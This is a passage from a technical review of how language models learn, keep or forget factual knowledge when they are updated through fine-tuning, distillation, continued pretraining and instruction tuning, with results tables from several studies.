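The fall disappeared in the researchers' cleaner version of the test, where SDFT neither learned the changed facts nor harmed the unchanged ones. An anchored model should behave this way, but ordinary fine-tuning, which has no anchor, produced the same result. GRPO is anchored by a penalty on moving away from an earlier version of the model, yet it ended the last round at about 0.22 on changed facts. The method labelled SDPO also reached 0.22, from a starting level of 0.17. The methods that learned nothing may have had too little training, and fine-tuning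 also had a learning rate one third of the others'.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a more careful test showing that an anchor can protect old facts without blocking new ones. The training penalized the model for moving away from its earlier outputs while it learned new facts. The model learned the new facts at about the normal pace and scored 0.91 on facts it had known before. Models trained with methods that restrict parameter changes scored between 0.78 and 0.84, close to ordinary fine-tuning.

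Replacing a fact is harder because the earlier model already has a definite answer. An anchor on the question of who heads the European Central Bank would pull the model back towards "Draghi" while the new examples pulled it towards "Lagarde". Anchoring only unrelated questions would avoid this conflict, but someone would first have to know which answers had changed. The paper's explanation is a reasonable prediction for this case, but its experiment doesn't confirm it.

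### Two ways to measure the teacher's lead

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, found a different obstacle to learning facts. Distillation can minimize the forward divergence, KL(teacher‖student), or the reverse, KL(student‖teacher). This choice greatly affects how well the student learns facts but has little effect on some skills.

The invented facts were tables that assigned a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model could only memorize them. The skill was combining tables in branching calculations. One teacher learned extra tables, and another practiced branching calculations. Students then learned from each teacher by on-policy distillation with the reverse divergence. Across four models, the students solved 79% of calculations with unfamiliar branching patterns but answered only 13% of questions about the extra tables correctly.

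Switching to the forward divergence raised the score on the extra tables from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B, and from 33% to 94% for Gemma-2-2B. Whether the student or the teacher had written the training answers made little difference for facts.

Tang and Yang explain that the reverse divergence weights errors by the student's own probabilities, so it barely penalizes the student for missing an answer it considers very unlikely. With an outdated fact, the penalty can be large, but little of the correction goes to the right answer. Let p be the student's probability for an answer and q the teacher's. At the first step, the push on the score behind that answer is

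reverse: p × [KL(student‖teacher) − ln(p/q)]

forward: q − p.

Suppose the student assigns 99% to "Draghi" and 1% to "Lagarde", and the teacher assigns 1% to "Draghi" and 99% to "Lagarde". The push towards "Lagarde" is 0.09 with the reverse divergence and 0.98 with the forward one. If the student assigns only 0.01% to "Lagarde", the push is about 0.001 with the reverse divergence and about 0.99 with the forward one.

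This helps explain why SDFT could learn about the 2025 disasters. Shenfeld and colleagues present SDFT with the reverse divergence but report that the forward divergence worked best in practice. The direction of the divergence can't explain SDFT's failure in the July comparison, because the version tested there reportedly used the forward divergence too.

Training with the reverse divergence also failed to teach the model real facts. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on 809 questions about recent facts fell from 11.3% to 9.6% after it learned from a teacher that scored 84.6%. On competition mathematics, learning from a different teacher raised Qwen3-4B's score from 17.4% to 23.9%. Tang and Yang did not report results for the forward divergence on the recent-fact questions, so how much it helps outside random tables is unknown.

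### Twenty facts in a row

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested something close to the original SDFT on facts. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one at a time. Most of the facts contradicted what the model had already learned, such as a metal that melts when it gets colder. In the distillation runs, the teacher was the current model with the new fact in its prompt. After the twentieth fact, the researchers tested the model on the first nineteen.

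| Training method | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on varied examples | 46% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse divergence | 31% |
| On-policy distillation, forward divergence | 27% |
| Distillation from the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Fine-tuning on a repeated statement | 1% |

The model again kept more of what it had learned when it trained on its own answers than when it trained on the teacher's. But ordinary fine-tuning did better than either on-policy version when each fact came with 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. The reverse divergence did no worse than the forward one here, so the difference that Tang and Yang found doesn't hold for every kind of fact.

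These invented facts contradict general expectations, for example that metals melt when heated. None of them replaces an answer the model had learned about the same subject, in the way that "Lagarde" replaces "Draghi".

O'Neill and colleagues then changed how they trained the model on one fact and on the ten that followed it. When the later facts came as repeated statements, the model correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact, however it had learned that fact. When they came as varied examples, it correctly answered 44% to 48%. The researchers note that repeating one sentence also changed the parameters more, so variety may not fully explain the difference. In the run of twenty repeated statements, 69% of the wrong answers about completely forgotten facts contained material from a fact learned later.

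## Do facts from pretraining reach the tasks, and can task training teach facts?

A model can use facts from further pretraining in its tasks, but many go unused because a model can memorize a sentence and still fail to answer a question about it. Training on questions and answers can also teach facts, but if it goes on too long, the model starts giving wrong answers about things it knew before.

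### Old facts after fine-tuning

Ordinary further pretraining on news nearly halved the share of unchanging facts that T5 could fill in. To see whether this loss carried over to tasks, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned each version of T5 on KILT, eleven datasets for tasks that require factual knowledge, such as answering questions, checking claims and identifying the person or place a name refers to. The datasets all come from Wikipedia, which was part of the text T5 was first trained on, so the scores measure what the model kept rather than what it learned from the news.

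The table compares the direct probes, which involved no fine-tuning, with six of the eleven datasets.

| Test | Before the update | After ordinary further pretraining | With an added encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct probes of unchanging facts | 24.17 | 12.89 | 20.29 |
| Natural Questions | 25.63 | 24.93 | 24.51 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 28.38 | 26.51 | 28.31 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 17.64 | 14.36 | 18.43 |
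| FEVER (checking claims) | 80.39 | 78.02 | 80.54 |
| T-REx (filling in facts) | 44.64 | 44.08 | 48.16 |
| Zero-shot relation extraction | 4.40 | 2.04 | 3.44 |

Ordinary further pretraining lowered all eleven scores, but nine of them fell by less than 7% of their starting value. The difference on Natural Questions was about 20 questions out of 2,837, which could easily be chance. The HotpotQA score fell by almost a fifth, and the relation extraction score fell by more than half.

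Jang and colleagues suggest that the models relearned old facts during fine-tuning, and that some test questions overlapped with training questions. Natural Questions gave plenty of opportunity for both, since T5 made 45 passes over 87,372 questions with their answers. Relation extraction gave much less, because its test covers 12 kinds of fact that don't occur among the 84 kinds in its training set. The loss there was about as severe as in the direct probes, but the score was very low to begin with, at about 164 right answers out of 3,724.

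Fine-tuning may also have restored access to facts that the model never lost, as in the experiments on spurious forgetting. Some of the tasks also require little recall of facts. In one of the tasks on names, the model can read up to 768 tokens of surrounding text, and in claim checking a guess is often right.

A score taken after fine-tuning therefore shows whether an update harms a developer who will fine-tune the model on plenty of task examples. Here the harm was mostly small. The score can't show whether the model kept the old facts after the update, or whether it would give them to someone who asks a question without fine-tuning it first. Testing this would require questions whose answers appear nowhere in the fine-tuning data, and a comparison model that was never trained on the old text.

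The version with the added encoder scored higher than the original T5 on six of the eleven datasets. Jang and colleagues conjecture that it learned to combine old and new facts stored in separate parameters, but one would expect six out of eleven by chance. The 3.5-point gain on T-REx is harder to attribute to chance, though this version also had 36 million more parameters than the original.

### Do new facts survive instruction tuning?

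KILT covers only old facts. Öncel and colleagues asked whether recent facts survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. They took OLMo2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with and without continued pretraining on recent web pages, and gave every version the same instruction tuning, followed by the same preference tuning with direct preference optimization. The data for both stages came from Tulu 3, a public collection.

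The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about news events after the models' original cutoff. The results for the updated Llama are from the version trained with the highest learning rate.

| Model | Multiple choice, instruction tuning | Multiple choice, both stages | True or false, instruction tuning | True or false, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B, not updated | 44 | 45 | 52 | 52 |
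| OLMo2-7B, updated | 46 | 46 | 57 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, not updated | 38 | 41 | 53 | 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, updated | 47 | 48 | 55 | 54 |

Öncel and colleagues conclude that the gains survive instruction tuning, and that preference tuning then helps OLMo2-7B and slightly hurts Llama-3.1-8B. The best evidence that the gains survive is Llama's nine-point lead on multiple choice. The other two updated versions of Llama, trained at a tenth of the learning rate, scored only 42 and 39 after instruction tuning, so updating at a low learning rate may leave little gain to detect after that stage.

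The results for OLMo2-7B are weaker than they look. Without the update, the instruction-tuned model had an F1 of 37 on the true-or-false questions, while a model that always gave the same answer would get about 33. It had nearly stopped distinguishing true statements from false ones, so much of the five-point gain may come from the update preventing this loss. On multiple choice, the updated model gained two points on events after the cutoff and two on events before it, which doesn't suggest that it learned new facts in particular.

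Preference tuning changed the updated models' scores by at most two points. The researchers caution that two models are too few to establish a difference between families.

Before instruction tuning, the update had added only two points to Llama's multiple-choice score, but after tuning, Llama's lead was nine points. If instruction tuning merely passed on the new facts, the lead shouldn't have grown. The update may have protected the model from some of the damage that instruction tuning does, or the change may come from the testing, since Öncel and colleagues scored the tuned models on written answers instead of multiple choice.

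### Stored but out of reach

A model can store a fact but fail to answer any question about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) worked out how this happens using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, always in that order. The researchers pretrained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on the biographies alone, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half.

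The model had memorized the text almost perfectly. Given a biography up to the point where a fact began, it predicted the fact's first token more than 99% of the time. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about people left out of fine-tuning. More than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name in the biographies. A model more than five times larger, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, did not do substantially better. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the pretrained parameters unchanged, helped only slightly, so forgetting wasn't the main cause of the low accuracy.

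This happens because a person's employer always appeared in the training text after the birth date, birth city, university and major. The model could therefore learn to predict the employer from all of these together, but a question gives only the name. To check this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. Right after the name, the classifier did about as well as guessing at identifying the employer. Its accuracy reached nearly 100% only at the last word before the employer.

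The remedy was to state the same facts in several ways.

| Biographies in pretraining | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order of facts | 41% |
| One wording, five orders of facts | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a different order | 96.6% |

When both the wording and the order varied, the classifier could recover nearly every fact as soon as the model had processed the name. Giving several biographies to only some people also improved the model's answers about the others, presumably because the model had learned to attach facts to names in general.

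For a model updated on news, this means that it matters how widely a fact is reported, as well as whether it is reported at all. Hundreds of articles report a new central bank head in different words, but a small town's new mayor may appear in only one. The model might reproduce that article and still be unable to name the mayor when asked.

Models like BERT, which fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it, did much worse. These models couldn't learn to answer questions about a fact, however varied the biographies were, unless the fact was a single word or several independent words. This is another reason updating BERT on recent text, as in the Reddit experiment, might do little for a task.

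### Practicing questions before reading

Allen-Zhu and Li's models were pretrained only on biographies. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, found a milder version of the same problem in Llama-2, which Meta had pretrained on ordinary text. They used the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about films of 2023, which were unlikely to be in the model's pretraining data. After ten passes through 256 articles, the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on them had fallen to about one, meaning it could predict almost every word with near certainty. But it answered only 27.6% of questions about them correctly, up from 9.5% before this training. With the right article in the prompt, the original model answered 72.2% correctly.

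Articles are harder to learn from than they seem because a sentence can state a fact without naming its subject. For example, the article on *Oppenheimer* mentions in passing that "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame", in a sentence that doesn't name the film. To say who edited *Oppenheimer*, the model must have connected Lame to the film during training.

Jiang and colleagues thought practice with questions might help the model make such connections. They wrote questions about 1,720 other articles on films and varied when the model saw the questions.

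| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| New articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All the articles, then practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Everything mixed together | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Practice questions with their articles, then new articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |

The last three rows use the same material, though not the same number of passes, so the order seems to matter a great deal. The smaller model reached 48.1% when it also practiced on the questions alone at the start. Forgetting the new articles doesn't explain why practicing last did worse, because the model scored 30.2% even when Jiang and colleagues kept showing it those articles during the practice stage.

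Practicing on questions about other subjects helped nearly as much as practicing on questions about films. The model scored 36.9%, compared with 23.6% for the usual order, so most of the advantage can't have come from learning what the test would ask about a film, such as its director or editor. The researchers also collected 93 similar questions that people had typed into Google. Practicing first raised the score on these from 21.5% to 29.0%, a difference of only about seven questions.

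Unlike Allen-Zhu and Li, they found that training on questions and answers after training on articles helped a little. They suggest the results differ because Llama-2's original pretraining already included questions and answers. The benefit disappeared when the model hadn't also been trained on the articles that the practice questions were about.

These results weigh against the order that Öncel and colleagues recommend, which is continued pretraining first and instruction tuning afterwards. A developer can do some of both by adding question-and-answer data to pretraining instead of saving it all for the end, as Allen-Zhu and Li advise. In their experiment, a model trained on the biographies mixed with questions about half of the people correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person.

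Jiang and colleagues also found that the more thoroughly the model learned the new articles, the worse it did on Natural Questions, which asks mostly about older facts.

### Rewriting the new text

Most news doesn't come with practice questions, but a language model can rewrite it. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend this for rare but important facts, and they argue that a small model is enough because it only has to rephrase the text it is given. Simple changes also helped, such as adding French translations of the biographies, which raised accuracy from 9.7% to about 40%. In an experiment with twenty facts, O'Neill and colleagues similarly found that varied examples worked far better than a repeated statement.

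In principle, rewriting could also help with outdated facts. In the Adler and Brandt example, with 25 versions of each of the four new sentences, Brandt would have 100 sentences to Adler's 96, and the best-fitting model would give Brandt a slightly higher probability. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test this, because none of their invented people changed jobs. Rewriting could also repeat a mistake many times in the training text if the rewriting model gets a name wrong.

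### Teaching facts through questions and answers

Fine-tuning data often contain facts that the model doesn't know. Researchers had long suspected that training a model to state such facts would teach it to hallucinate (give false answers as if they were true). Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

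They first sorted the facts by what the model already knew. They asked it each question with ten different prompts, collected 17 answers per prompt, and called a fact unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on separate questions. The test answers weren't in the training data, so the model had to rely on what it knew from pretraining.

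PaLM 2-S learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training set beforehand made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 passes the model had learned everything in the set, and the more unknown facts the set contained, the lower the held-out accuracy was.

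A simple equation describes most of the variation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k is the number of known facts the model has learned, as a share of the training set, and u is the same for unknown facts. If the model learns unknown facts that make up a tenth of the set, its accuracy falls by about 0.8 points. The effect also reached kinds of question that were absent from training, at a little over a third of the strength.

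Training only on unknown facts did the most damage. On facts that the original model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping training early, removing unknown facts, or replacing their answers with "I don't know". With half of the training facts unknown, the model trained with "I don't know" answers was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, compared with 43.0% for a model that answered everything. But it answered only 58.7% of all the questions, so it gave fewer correct answers, about 36 per hundred questions compared with 43.

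None of these remedies helps someone who wants the model to learn the unknown facts. If a model always answers "Draghi", then "Lagarde" is unknown by this definition, so almost all the questions in a set about recent changes would be of the harmful kind. However, the experiment used one older model, one wording per fact and up to 50 passes, without the other data that developers normally mix in.

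### What later work confirmed and revised

Later research offers a reason for the false answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes work from the same year in which a model that had learned new facts gave their answers a higher probability even in unrelated contexts. Palit and colleagues explain forgetting similarly, saying that training makes every answer in the new pool more probable. On this view, a model trained heavily on Lagarde's appointment might start to name her as the head of other institutions. The false answers would then come from applying new facts in the wrong contexts, not from a learned general tendency to invent answers.

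The 2025 paper also criticizes earlier studies for mostly mixing several types of knowledge in training and testing only questions answered from memory. Conclusions about long written answers, for example, need separate evidence, as Gekhman and colleagues acknowledged.

The harm now looks at least partly avoidable, since a penalty on moving away from earlier outputs preserved most of the old facts in the 2026 experiment. Fine-tuning can also teach new facts well, as it did when Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned on questions and answers about the disasters of 2025.

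*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that instruction tuning with LoRA mostly changed how a model began its responses and added no new knowledge. Full fine-tuning seemed to add some, yet models fully tuned on 326 times as much data gave worse answers than LoRA models tuned on 1,000 examples. But Öncel and colleagues found that a large enough LoRA learned as much from recent web pages as full training did. So LoRA itself doesn't prevent a model from learning facts, and the small amount of instruction data is a likelier explanation for the missing knowledge.

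### Company documents and lost manners

Further pretraining is riskier when the model is already a finished chatbot. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes an attempt to build an assistant that knew the company's internal documents. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, which had already been through chat training, on the documents. They tested it with questions about the documents and with a standard benchmark for following instructions, such as a request for a particular format.

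| Version of the model | Questions about documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 version after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on the documents alone taught the model the most about them but nearly halved its score for following instructions. Adding chat data, made up of Qwen3-8B's own replies to Tulu 3 prompts, prevented most of that loss, but no mixture prevented all of it. With LoRA, the model learned less and still lost some of its earlier behavior.

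The researchers then restored most of the lost behavior by on-policy distillation on Tulu 3 prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

The score on the documents also rose from 36% to 41%. The teacher had never seen the documents, so it can't have supplied the facts. More likely, the updated model had already stored them and became better at answering questions, although a five-point gain on one private test could also be partly luck. The original model scored 18%, so some of the answers could be guessed.

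Fine-tuning on a fixed set of the model's own replies didn't work as well. When Thinking Machines tried this with the larger Qwen3-32B, the model's score for following instructions fell at every practical learning rate. They attribute the drop to each small batch being an imperfect sample of the model's behavior. Training on it shifts the model slightly, so the stored replies no longer quite match what the model would write. In distillation, the model keeps writing new replies and the teacher stays fixed, so these errors don't build up.

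Thinking Machines propose training on new material, then distilling from the earlier model, and alternating these two steps. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) likens the problem this addresses to one that the developers of GLM-5, a large Chinese model, had to solve, where each stage of reinforcement learning can erase what the model learned in the previous one.

The company's documents added facts and, as far as the test shows, replaced none. News can change existing facts, so after an update on news, distilling from the earlier model would pull answers back towards old ones such as "Draghi". Any method that anchors the updated model to the earlier one would have the same problem. The developer could avoid it by keeping prompts about changed facts out of the distillation stage or by putting the new facts in the teacher's prompt.
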